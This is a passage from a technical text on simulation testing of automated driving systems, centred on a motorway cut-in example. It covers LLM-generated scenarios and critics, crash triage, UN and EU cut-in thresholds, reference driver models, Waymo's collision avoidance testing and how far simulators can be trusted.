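The scenario runs and looks like a cut-in on video, but it sets the 12-metre gap when the other car starts to move sideways, not when its side crosses the lane line. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has to move 0.85 metres to reach the line. That takes 0.85 seconds, during which the ego vehicle gains 8.5 metres, so the gap is only 3.5 metres when the other car reaches the line. The ego vehicle crashes with both settings, and the developers wrongly conclude that the alternative setting does not help.

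Varying the draft makes the error worse. At a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, the ego vehicle gains 17 metres and is level with the other car when that car crosses the line. A short script that reads the gap from the log at that moment would catch the error in every variation, without a person or a second model.

Default values can cause similar errors. If Chat2Scenic's confidence in its choice of map is below 60%, it uses Town05, a CARLA map that Safa and colleagues use for urban junctions. If a report omits a vehicle's direction, the pipeline by Safa and colleagues makes the vehicle come from the opposite direction, because they consider that the riskiest case. A reported cut-in could therefore become a head-on approach. The software should give reviewers a list of the defaults it filled in for each scenario.

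People still do most of the checking of whether a scene matches its request. For Chat2Scenic, human evaluators rated how well the scenarios that ran matched their requests, and the average score was 76%. Weather and time of day scored 96%, but moving objects, which matter most in a cut-in, scored only 58%. Multiplying the share of scenarios that ran by their average score gives an overall score of 58%.

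Safa and colleagues compared the model's forms for 50 crashes with forms people had written. The model's forms were fully correct on weather and roads, 98% correct on which rules were broken, and 97% correct on the vehicles. A correct form can still produce a wrong scene, so two people also rated 20 simulated samples. Over 80% of their ratings were full matches on two of the road layouts.

In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) used an unnamed language model to turn hazard analyses into CARLA code for situations that included an aggressive cut-in. Of 200 scenarios, 94.2% had correct syntax, 91.5% matched the description and 89.3% were complete. They used manual review and automated replay to check whether scenarios matched the description. If each figure is a share of scenarios, as few as 75% may have passed all three checks.

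Models that can process images could take over some of this reviewing. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (2026) describes a system that finds situations in recorded drives. It uses Qwen3-VL to look at the frames and discards a result if the event did not happen. The same filter could remove generated cut-in scenarios in which no vehicle cuts in. Its decisions should not be final, because in one study that Song and colleagues cite, such models agreed with people only about 70% of the time.

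Software can judge whether a scenario is physically plausible more easily than whether a driver would behave that way. In PlannerForge, the model changes a vehicle's route or driving style, and a traffic simulator computes the resulting path. At least 94% of these edits were physically valid, compared with 31% for an earlier system. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies and 10 earlier surveys and found little attention to human factors. It also found no standard measures of quality, so percentages from different studies cannot be used to rank the systems.

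A scenario can pass the first three checks and still be a poor test. Safa and colleagues reconstructed one crash that began with brake failure, and their scenario forced the ego vehicle into a T-junction, as in the crash report. They rightly count this as a successful reconstruction, but it reveals little about how the ADS makes decisions at junctions. It could be useful for testing how the ADS handles brake failure.

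### Do reviewers and rules limit the model?

Hodge and colleagues argue that methods with a human in the loop or fixed rules restrict a language model's ability to produce diverse and rare scenarios. Some evidence supports the claim about fixed rules. The form that Safa and colleagues use lists only cars and trucks, so it has no entry for the motorcycle that the cut-in scenario allows. ChatScene's poor results on new descriptions also suggest that a library of stored snippets is limiting.

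The York experiment compared the models' layouts only with two kinds of random layout, so it does not test the claim about people. The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles on the models' layouts. The results on diversity were mixed: the shortest possible routes varied more in length than in the random layouts, but the obstacles covered less of the room, and the models' layouts usually had the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles. If every allowed number was equally likely in the random layouts, they averaged 5.5 or 7.5 obstacles and 10.5 tiles. More obstacles and tiles generally make a course harder, whatever method is used to place them. A comparison with random layouts of ten obstacles and 20 tiles would show whether the models' placement adds anything.

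The second model also missed violations of written rules. Some layouts exceeded the prompts' limit of ten obstacles. The requirements called for tiles in random order, but the descriptions of the two layouts with the lowest rewards put them in sequence from 1 to 20. Hodge and colleagues recommend enforcing the obstacle limit with a fixed rule, checked by ordinary software.

They also propose grouping the models' descriptions by theme to explain failures, but the descriptions can mislead. One revised layout was described as improving reliability and reducing crashes. Collisions over 50 runs fell from 144 to 89, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs instead of 2. Another entry in their hazard report concerns tiles behind gaps narrower than the robot. If there is no other way to reach them, the robot cannot finish the course, much as no driver could avoid some cut-ins.

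It is uncertain how much of this carries over to road traffic. A strange arrangement of fixed obstacles is still possible, but a strange driver may behave in ways no real driver would. Scenarios in which a driver cuts in therefore need more review than obstacle layouts.

Other researchers keep people involved because the models still make mistakes. *AgentDrive* (2026) summarises a study by Lebioda and colleagues in which language models wrote working CARLA code, but people had to correct errors and omissions. This is good evidence for human review, but it does not show that review preserves the diversity of the scenarios. Testing that would require a trial in which the same model generates road scenarios with and without reviewers.

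Until someone tests the alternatives, it makes sense to have people review scenarios after the model generates them. If an engineer writes every request, the results are limited to what that engineer can imagine, whereas a reviewer excludes only the scenarios they reject. The team can label the rejected scenarios and keep them, as the French guidance recommends for risk analysis.

### When related models write, judge and drive

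Hodge and colleagues chose a separate critic because they had noticed "confirmation bias" when Qwen criticised its own scenarios. They give no figures, but an invented example shows how much this bias could matter. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts contain an error and the critic catches 80% of errors. It misses 4, so about 5% of the approved drafts are wrong. Now suppose half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the writer and the critic share. The critic misses all 10 of those and 2 of the others, so about 13% of the approved drafts are wrong. It also approves more drafts, which the team may mistake for better quality.

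The problem grows when the same model is also used to improve the driving. PlannerForge uses language models to write scenarios, interpret the results and adjust the settings of a motion planner. In tests on 400 scenarios, this tuning raised the planner's success rate from 50.4% to 70.2% and reduced collisions from 19.0% to 8.4%. But if a team used such a system from end to end and the model never wrote a scenario with a slow drift across the lane line, the tests would not reveal the late braking that slow drifts cause, and the tuning would not address it, though the scores could still improve.

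The planners in PlannerForge are not language models, but other systems, such as DualAD, use a language model to set the car's speed from a text description of the scene. If a related model wrote and judged the tests, the planning, test writing and judging might all be limited to the same narrow range of cut-ins. This risk is inferred from how the models work rather than measured.

Using models from different companies should help, but it does not guarantee independent judgement because the models learn from much of the same text. A team can measure part of the problem by planting errors. It could take 50 correct cut-in scenarios, move the 12-metre gap to the wrong moment in 25 of them, and count how many of the 25 errors the critic catches and how many of the correct scenarios it rejects. Situations that the models never write still have to come from recorded traffic, incident reports and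 test drivers.

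## Deciding which simulated crashes count as failures

A night of simulation can end with hundreds of crashes, and engineers have to decide which of them the developers should fix. Suppose that the cut-in searches return 600. In one of them, the other car crosses the lane line 12 metres ahead at a sideways speed of 1 m/s, the closing speed is 10 m/s, and the toy ego vehicle hits it. The team could sort the crashes in six steps:

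1. Engineers rerun each crash with the same software and the same random seed. Twelve do not recur. These go on a separate list, because a crash that depends on the timing of messages inside the software could also happen on the road.
2. They look for simulator faults, such as a car that brakes harder than its tyres allow, and set aside 28 crashes.
3. They check whether the traffic is plausible, and set aside 60 crashes in which the other car moves as no real car or driver would. Rude cut-ins stay in.
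4. They ask whether a competent driver would have avoided the crash, and set aside 300 that nobody could have avoided.
5. They group duplicates. The remaining 200 crashes fall into nine groups.
6. They assign a cause to each group, such as a tracker that places the other car in the wrong lane.

The quick steps come first, since a rerun takes a minute of computing and finding a cause may take an engineer several days. Grouping comes after the fourth step because two crashes can look the same on video even when a driver could have avoided only one. The fourth step removes the most crashes and depends most on judgement.

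### Pass/fail rules

Engineers sort only the runs that a pass/fail rule has flagged, so a crude rule can hide failures from them. Many studies count a run as a failure only if the car leaves its lane. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) shows two runs that pass under this rule. In one, the car ignores a speed bump and heads for solid posts at 50 km/h. In the other, it drives through a red light.

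A rule that counts only collisions has similar gaps, because it passes a car that avoids a crash only by braking violently. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue that scenario tests focus on avoiding collisions and lack a way to assess good driving as a whole. They propose criteria that apply both to single scenarios and to overall behaviour.

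The European Commission words its requirements so that testers can derive a pass/fail criterion for every safety-relevant combination of parameters in the ODD, including combinations that nobody has tested. For cut-ins, it gives the criterion as a formula.

### The legal criterion for cut-ins

UN Regulation 157, from the United Nations commission UNECE, covers automated lane keeping systems, which may drive at up to 130 km/h. The vehicle must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if

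TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 s

Here v is the closing speed in m/s, and 6 is the assumed braking in m/s². The first term is the braking distance, v²/12, divided by the closing speed, and the second allows for delay. The rule applies only if the other car holds a steady speed below the ego vehicle's and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The TTC counts from the moment the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking.

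EU Regulation 2022/1426 uses the same form with a shorter delay. It assumes 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. Its table of thresholds fits v/12 + 0.25 s, where 0.25 is the initial 0.1 seconds plus half of the 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the UN threshold is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres, and the EU threshold is 1.08 seconds, or 10.8 metres.

The toy vehicle crashes at any gap below 13.3 metres. It therefore seems to breach the UN rule at gaps between 11.8 and 13.3 metres, and the EU rule at gaps between 10.8 and 13.3 metres. That would be correct if everyone measured the gap at the same moment. But the team measures it when the side of the other car crosses the line, and the law measures it 30 centimetres later. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s this takes 0.3 seconds, and the gap shrinks by 3 metres. On the team's measure, the thresholds are 14.8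 and 13.8 metres, so none of the toy vehicle's crashes at these speeds breaches either rule. (This treats the tyre as flush with the side of the car and the marking as a thin line.)

Which crashes count as failures also depends on how hard the vehicle is assumed to brake. For vehicles with standing passengers, the EU formula assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s² after a cut-in, to protect the people on board. At 10 m/s, such a vehicle has to avoid the collision only if the gap exceeds 22.4 metres. The rule for automated valet parking is stricter. Under the European Commission's 2026 amendment, a car that parks itself, at no more than 30 km/h, must avoid every collision with road users who cut in, and the approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria.

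A crash below the threshold may still count against the developer. UNECE's text also forbids any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" and requires the system to anticipate cut-ins. When the formula does not apply, the system may not switch off or unreasonably change its strategy. To judge whether a crash was preventable, somebody has to decide what a good driver could have prevented.

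### Reference drivers

A reference driver is a model of a competent human driver. Testers put it through the same scenario as the ADS, and if the model avoids the crash, the ADS should have avoided it too. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risk in time and "competent" as driving skill, which is most evident in critical situations. The paper warns that an overly careful driver would make the vehicle less useful as transport.

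Regulation 157 includes two such models as guidance. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) describe both in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. The first model detects a cut-in once the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It reacts 1.15 seconds later, but brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds, and takes another 0.6 seconds to reach its full braking of 7.6 m/s². The second predicts whether the two paths will conflict and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 6 m/s².

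The first model is simple enough to apply to the cut-in by hand. If the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s, the model starts to brake 0.68 seconds after the car crosses the line, and the required gap is 16.2 metres. If the car drifts across at 0.5 m/s, there is more warning, so the model starts to brake 0.2 seconds after the crossing and the required gap is only 11.5 metres.

The table gives the gap above which each benchmark avoids the crash, or above which the law requires the ADS to avoid it. Each gap is the distance in metres when the other car crosses the line, with a closing speed of 10 m/s. The formulas assume steady speeds until the legal measuring point.

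| Benchmark | Sideways speed 1 m/s | Sideways speed 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Toy ego vehicle | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Its alternative setting | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| UN formula | 14.8 | 17.8 |
| EU formula | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| First UN reference driver | 16.2 | 11.5 |

At a drift speed of 1 m/s, only the alternative setting avoids the crash at 12 metres. At 0.5 m/s, the reference driver also avoids it, but the formulas still do not require the ADS to. A slow drift gives a person more time to notice the other car, but it also lets the gap shrink further before the tyre reaches the legal measuring point, so the formulas require less of the ADS. A team that used only the formulas would dismiss crashes in the slow drifts where a late tracker does the most harm.

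Reference drivers can be wrong too. Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on public roads. In each, a slower car cut in and the volunteer braked to avoid it. The researchers removed the volunteer's braking from the record and replaced it with each model's response. Without any response, 24 of the 38 near-crashes would have ended in a crash.

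The first model braked in 34 events. It braked later than the human driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of 0.5 seconds over all 34, and it crashed in three. In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly, and the model's reaction time does not change with urgency. The second model never crashed. It braked before the human driver in 28 of the 38 events, and its median braking time was 0.7 seconds earlier than the driver's. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away.

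The two errors have opposite effects on the sorting. With the first model, a team may call a crash unavoidable that ordinary drivers avoid. The second model may slow down for a harmless wobble and so happen to avoid a sudden cut-in a moment later. The crash then looks preventable, even though a careful person would have hit the other car.

The sample is small, and because it was limited to near-crashes, none of the human drivers in it crashed. This probably matters little, since only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The sample also excluded drivers who were in danger partly because of distraction, but two thirds of those included were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were about average or somewhat worse, which makes the first model's late braking harder to excuse.

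Newer rules keep the standard but do not prescribe a method for applying it. A draft global regulation from January 2026 requires an ADS to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). In May, Britain proposed guidance that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply that level, whether with a reference driver or an approach based on behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Two manufacturers could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the same crash counts as a failure, so their explanations need as much scrutiny as their results.

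### Waymo's collision avoidance testing

The most detailed account of a reference driver in use comes from a developer, Waymo. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company tested its software before starting driverless services in San Francisco and central Phoenix. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) had already outlined the testing programme, which covers situations in which another road user does something surprising and the ADS has to respond urgently.

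Waymo's reference driver is a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. No real driver is attentive all the time, so this is a higher standard than average driving. The model's response time comes from data on human drivers who were looking at the road. It is shorter when the surprise develops quickly, and shorter for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. Waymo simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best result, although a person would have to choose one. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% in the responding role.

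Engineers chose scenarios by combining a systematic description of possible conflicts with crash records, recorded driving and earlier tests. They avoided filling the set with scenarios that the reference driver would handle easily or could not get through without a collision, since these do not separate good responses from bad ones. They checked each group of scenarios by varying the reference driver's response time, and added more scenarios to the group if the driver's failure rate did not change significantly.

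The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of the scenarios involved a pedestrian or cyclist. To pass, the ADS could not have more collisions than the reference driver in any group, or more events with a substantial risk of serious injury. The threshold for a substantial risk was 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Kusano and colleagues report that the ADS met the criterion, but not how many collisions either driver had.

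Across about ten runs of the evaluation with the same software, the collision score varied by at most 1.5% of a group's scenarios in 95% of comparisons. This variation is small, but it could still change a result near the limit from pass to fail. The scenario set was also incomplete. Reviewers examined 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over on the road, and 106 (25%) had no counterpart in the set. Of these, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. Waymo added scenarios to cover the 106 collisions.

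The criterion has some notable limits:

- The ADS can do worse than the reference driver in single scenarios and still pass, as long as its group total is good enough.
- The scenarios carry no weights for exposure, so the result is not a crash rate.
- The collision count leaves out non-frontal impacts and any impact while the ADS is stationary. Waymo argues that the reference driver would have the same outcome in these cases. That is doubtful if the ADS brakes harder, because a car behind might then hit only the ADS. The programme does not estimate the risk of such secondary crashes.
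- The roads had speed limits of up to 30 mph, so the results do not cover the motorway cut-in.

Much still depends on reviewers' judgment. In one group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing, Waymo's new software had more simulated collisions than the previous version. Reviewers found that the new software braked early and hard, while the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. They judged the new behaviour more cautious, and since the ADS still met the criterion, Waymo did not test this further. The explanation is plausible, but it was Waymo's own staff who decided that the increase in collisions did not matter.

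### How people and language models rate driving

If reviewers make the final decision, it matters how reliably people judge a simulated drive. Birchler and colleagues had 50 people watch simulated drives on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset, and rate their safety from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). The researchers compared these ratings with the rule that fails a car for leaving its lane.

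People generally agreed with the rule, rating passing runs as safer than failing ones. Obstacles made failing runs seem much less safe but made no significant difference to ratings of passing runs. The headset made no significant difference either (p = 0.16). In another part of the study, participants felt significantly safer when they could control the car's speed (p = 0.013), although the car steered itself and could still go off the road. Feeling safe is therefore a poor substitute for a pass/fail rule. These results compare groups of ratings, so they do not show how often two people would agree about the same run. One participant who did not consider a run unsafe wrote, "Car was driving well. Only at the end it went off the road".

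During the plausibility check, a reviewer who calls a cut-in unrealistic may be reacting to the graphics. When the study's researchers sorted participants' remarks about realism, 46 of the 141 entries concerned the look of objects and surroundings, 27 concerned physical motion, and only 10 concerned traffic rules and common sense on the road. Perceptions of realism also varied with age. The team should therefore ask the reviewer which movement was unrealistic and check it against recorded traffic.

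Language models can rate far more drives than people can. In *Toward the intelligence evaluation of high-level autonomous vehicles*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one rate recorded real-world driving, then trained a neural network to predict its ratings from measurements of the drive. They report that the language model's ratings passed a "Turing test" 86.75% of the time, and that the network's ratings aligned closely with those of human experts in data from a driving competition. If "Turing test" has its usual meaning here, the 86.75% is how often the ratings could pass for a person's. It is not a rate of agreement on individual drives, since a rating can sound human and still be wrong. Such a model could help decide which crashes people review first, but there is little reason yet to let it dismiss any.

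### Crashes that the team dismisses

In the invented example, 400 of the 600 crashes are not reported to the developers as failures, but some of them may involve real defects. The people who sort the crashes may have built the software or have a release date to meet, so they may be tempted to label a crash "unrealistic" or "unavoidable" when it is hard to explain.

The objection holds even when a crash is correctly labelled unavoidable. In the crash at 12 metres and 1 m/s, the toy vehicle hits the other car at a relative speed of 4 m/s. The first UN reference driver would hit it at about 8 m/s, so the crash is unavoidable by that standard. An ADS that never braked would hit it at 10 m/s and get the same label, despite having a serious fault. Comparing impact speeds as well as outcomes would reveal the fault, and Waymo does something similar by counting serious injury events.

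It is better to keep sorting the crashes and make wrong dismissals easier to find than to send every crash to the developers. If developers received every crash, they would spend most of their time on cases like the 5-metre cut-in at 15 m/s, and might end up with a car that brakes whenever a nearby car drifts slightly.

The first safeguard is to record a reason for every dismissed crash, along with the evidence and the name of the person who dismissed it. The reason needs to be specific enough for another engineer to check, such as "the other car jumps two metres sideways between time steps" rather than "unrealistic". The European Commission's model test report has entries for the acceptability criteria and the measured quantities, and manufacturers must document how they track failures. A log of dismissals would fit easily into those records.

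The second is another reviewer, preferably from outside the development team, who judges the run without seeing the first verdict. Simple percentages make their agreement look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers each dismiss 86 of the same 100 crashes, and agree on 88 verdicts. Because both dismiss so many, they would agree on about 76 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

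κ = (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.5

The reviewers' agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The 12 crashes they disagree on should stay undecided until someone has examined the logs.

The third is to re-examine a sample of the dismissed crashes. If the team draws 40 of the 400 at random and finds no mistakes, up to 27 wrong dismissals could still remain, at 95% confidence. The sample would contain only about one of the 12 crashes that did not recur and three of the 28 that engineers blamed on the simulator, so the team should re-examine every crash in those two groups. If it finds a wrong dismissal, it should reopen every crash dismissed for the same reason.

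## Checking whether the simulator can be trusted

Engineers sorted the 600 crashes from the cut-in searches and attributed 28 to simulator errors. Because only crashes lead anyone to read the log, an error that makes the car look safer can go unnoticed until the car is on the road.

Suppose the simulated toy vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², as it has so far, but the real car manages only 5 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the simulated car needs a gap of 13.3 metres, and the real one needs 5 + 10²/10 = 15 metres. If another car cuts in 14 metres ahead, the run passes in simulation with 0.7 metres to spare, but the real car hits the other one at about 3 m/s, which makes this a *missed failure*. If the simulated brakes were weaker than the real ones, the same cut-in could produce a *false alarm*, a simulated crash that would not happen on the road.

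A false alarm takes an engineer a few hours to investigate, and at worst the developers change software that was fine. A missed failure is worse because nobody investigates it. In this example, if cut-ins are spread evenly over the gaps and closing speeds in the test space, the real car crashes in 13% of them but the simulated car crashes in only 11%, so the simulator misses about one real crash in six.

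### What can be wrong

Brakes are only one source of error. The figures below are invented and show how much more room the real car would need than the simulated one at a closing speed of 10 m/s.

| Part of the simulator | Error in the cut-in | Extra gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The simulated radar reports the other car 0.2 seconds sooner than the real one | 2.0 m |
| Vehicle dynamics | The simulated car brakes at 6 m/s² and the real one at 5 m/s² | 1.7 m |
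| Other road users | The modelled driver holds speed after cutting in, but a real one brakes gently at 1 m/s² | 2.8 m |
| Timing | The simulator pauses for the 0.1 seconds that the ADS spends computing, but real traffic does not | 1.0 m |

Timing errors are easy to overlook because they come from how the programs are connected. A simulator advances in steps. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran the CARLA simulator in steps of 0.15 seconds, so a gap closing at 10 m/s shrinks by 1.5 metres with each step. Messages can also go missing. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) connected a pedestrian detector to a commercial simulator, and about one message in five was lost. The study ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result.

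Many fast simulators leave out the sensors and give the ADS the true position of every vehicle, which overstates how well it would perform with real sensors. A *perception error model* reduces this bias by adding errors to the true positions, such as missed vehicles, wrong distances and late reports. It needs far less computing than simulating camera images, and engineers can fit it to errors recorded on real drives.

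Matching the tracker's average error rate is not enough to make the simulator trustworthy, because real errors come in runs. Suppose that the tracker reports ten times a second and misses the other car in 10% of reports. If the model draws each miss independently, the chance of five misses in a row is one in 100,000. If the real misses come in half-second blocks, for example because a lorry partly hides the car, the tracker misses the car throughout one in every ten half-second blocks. The gap between the vehicles can shrink by 5 metres during each of those blocks. The model would have the correct miss rate but make the ADS look much safer than it is.

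### Why a search finds the errors

Even a rare simulator fault can cause most of the crashes found in simulation. If a fault causes a false crash in one scenario in 10,000, and a mature ADS really fails in only one in a million, random sampling will turn up about a hundred false crashes for every real one. The share of false crashes grows as the ADS improves.

An evolutionary search makes this worse by breeding more scenarios from any faulty run that scores well. It also tends to move away from dangerous scenarios that look safe in the simulator, because they score poorly.

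In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) measured how many of the failures found by a search are specific to one simulator. They tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators and counted a failure as valid if it also occurred in another simulator. On average, only 47% of the failures from single-simulator searches were valid. They then ran every scenario in two simulators during the search and rewarded scenarios in which the lane-keeping system performed badly in both, which raised the share to 70%. Searching in each simulator separately and combining the results gave 65%.

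Agreement between simulators is useful evidence against a false alarm but weaker evidence against a missed failure, because two simulators can share an error. If both wrongly assume the toy vehicle can brake at 6 m/s², the vehicle will pass the 14-metre cut-in test in both.

### Repeating a test

Before comparing a simulator with anything else, the team should check that it gives the same result each time it runs the same test. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving software, and ran each test several times without changing anything. The share of tests that passed on some runs and failed on others ranged from 1% to 74%, depending on the combination and the requirement. In one test, the car avoided a cyclist ahead on one run and hit the cyclist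 on the next. In another, the car usually drove normally but once left the road, crossed a parking lot and crashed into a building.

Part of this variation could come from the driving software. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, tried to rule this out by using a trained driving model whose randomness they could control. They cut CARLA's standard benchmark routes into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each ten times. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number of violations changed from run to run. At one four-way junction, depending on the run, the car got through safely, got stuck facing another car, hit that car, or hit both that car and a motorcyclist. In the least consistent scenario, a software bug let the car drive through a street barrier.

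The same researchers found no such variation in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. That makes its results easier to reproduce, but a repeatable simulator can still model braking inaccurately.

Some randomness is deliberate, as when a simulator draws a driver's reaction time from a distribution, and a fixed seed makes the run repeatable. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to measure the variance of such models and to be able to rerun them exactly. Estimating how often a crash happens takes runs with different seeds, because an exact rerun only repeats the same outcome.

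Reruns matter most for scenarios that passed. If a cut-in crashes in 30% of runs, a single run will miss the crash 70% of the time, five runs will all miss it 17% of the time, and ten runs about 3%. Amini and colleagues compared random testing that ran each test once with random testing that ran each test several times and kept the worst result. Repeating the tests found between 12 and 888 more failures. Rerunning everything ten times would use up the cut-in budget, so the team could rerun only the passes in which the cars came within a metre or two of each other. The team could also use a classifier to choose which passes to rerun. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise inconsistent tests from a single run, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 82% to 96%.

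### The same tests in two simulators

Borg and colleagues used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test software that warns a driver about pedestrians. They kept the scene as plain as they could, with a straight road, one pedestrian crossing from the right, and no buildings or shadows. The search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position. It ran 40 times in each simulator and produced 400 scenarios per simulator, all collisions or near misses. A scenario counted as unsafe if the software also failed to detect the pedestrian.

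| Scenarios found in | Unsafe there | Still unsafe in the other simulator | Safe there | Unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 164 | 0 |

A team that started with Pro-SiVIC and checked its results in PreScan would conclude that the two simulators agree well, but it would conclude the opposite if it started with PreScan. Cross-checks therefore need to run in both directions.

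Decision trees built from the two sets of results also described different dangerous regions. The only consistent finding was that the software failed when the car drove at 72 km/h or more. An engineer who used such a tree to guide a search, as in the method described earlier, might be relying on peculiarities of the simulator. TTC was the least consistent of the three measures that guided the search. For 195 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC scenarios, the smallest TTC differed by more than 3.5 seconds in PreScan. Many of these differences probably arose because the software recorded a TTC of 4 seconds whenever the sensor had not detected the pedestrian. Distances were more consistent, so a team that compares simulators should look at distance as well as TTC, even though the legal rule for cut-ins uses TTC.

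The *SimFusion* experiments included a motorway-style cut-in. Sorokin and colleagues tested Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system, in CARLA and in a much simpler simulator that gives the software the true positions of other vehicles. A run failed if the time to collision (TTC) fell below half a second. In six searches of two and a half hours each, searches in the simple simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failures that were confirmed in CARLA. Searches in CARLA alone ran about half as many tests and found an average of 129 failures each.

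To address this, the researchers trained a classifier to predict, from a scenario's parameters, whether the two simulators would agree. If it predicted agreement with more than 80% confidence, they ran the scenario in the simple simulator; otherwise, they ran it in CARLA. This raised the average to 177 confirmed failures per search, but the method missed some failures. In a test with a crossing pedestrian, the researchers reran in CARLA a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, and 20% failed. For a second driving system on a highway, 16% failed.

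A high rate of agreement can also mislead. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one of the two driving systems and 62.3% for the other (the paper is inconsistent about which system had which rate). Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, so nearly all the agreement was on runs that passed. The paper also contradicts itself on whether false alarms or missed failures were more common. A useful report would give the two error rates separately.

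### Simulated and physical cars

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a simulator with a physical car, a 1:16 scale model that followed an 11-metre indoor track at walking pace, without traffic. The simulated car had the same camera settings and drove on a track built from a photograph of the real one. Three neural networks steered in turn while the researchers corrupted the camera images with blur, noise, fog and similar effects, or added patterns designed to mislead the networks. The researchers ran 642 laps, half of them simulated.

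With corrupted images, the result was equally severe in simulation and on the real car in 58% of 285 comparisons, worse on the real car in 27%, and worse in simulation in 15%. With the misleading patterns, by contrast, the simulated car did worse in 16 of 36 comparisons and the real car did worse in none. The real car failed 25 of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed.

Those 25 missed failures can't be attributed to the simulator alone. Stocco and colleagues trained a separate copy of each network for each setting, using images from that setting, so the software differed too. To look for missed failures with fewer real-car tests, they also measured how uncertain each network was during the simulated laps. Repeating only the most uncertain half of the passed tests on the real car would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures. The cut-off came from the same data, so it might work less well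 elsewhere.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, went further by finding out which part of the simulator caused the differences. They used a similar small car, with a camera and a depth sensor, and had it avoid fixed obstacles. They tested modular software, which has separate parts for perception, planning and control, and an end-to-end neural network that goes straight from images to steering. Besides the real car and the full simulation, they tried two mixtures. In one, a real car moved around the room while the software received simulated images. In the other, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table gives the number of runs that failed:

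| Software and course | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated images | Real car, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles near bends | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, obstacles near bends | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The same simulator missed real failures of one system and showed failures of the other that did not occur in reality. With the end-to-end network it did both, depending on the room. A team therefore cannot correct for simulator error by assuming that its simulator is slightly optimistic and adding a fixed margin.

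The researchers then gave the modular software the exact positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs succeeded, so the missed failures came from perception, not from steering or braking. This is a good argument for perception error models, since a simulator that supplies exact positions would have hidden the problem.

Both studies used toy-sized cars at low speed, with nothing else moving. Even in this simple setting, a carefully built simulator could give the wrong result. A motorway simulator has more to model and therefore more possible sources of error, but the studies do not show how often it is wrong about a cut-in.

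Crashing full-size cars is expensive, so researchers look for substitutes. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined the results of two general-purpose simulators and found that the combination predicted the failures of a digital twin (a simulation built to match one particular vehicle) better than either simulator alone. Because the twin is also a simulation, the combined results can show which virtual tests are worth repeating on a track, but they cannot replace track testing.

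### Establishing credibility

No simulator is accurate in general. It can only be accurate enough for a particular use, and the team has to produce evidence of that. For the cut-in, the work might go like this:

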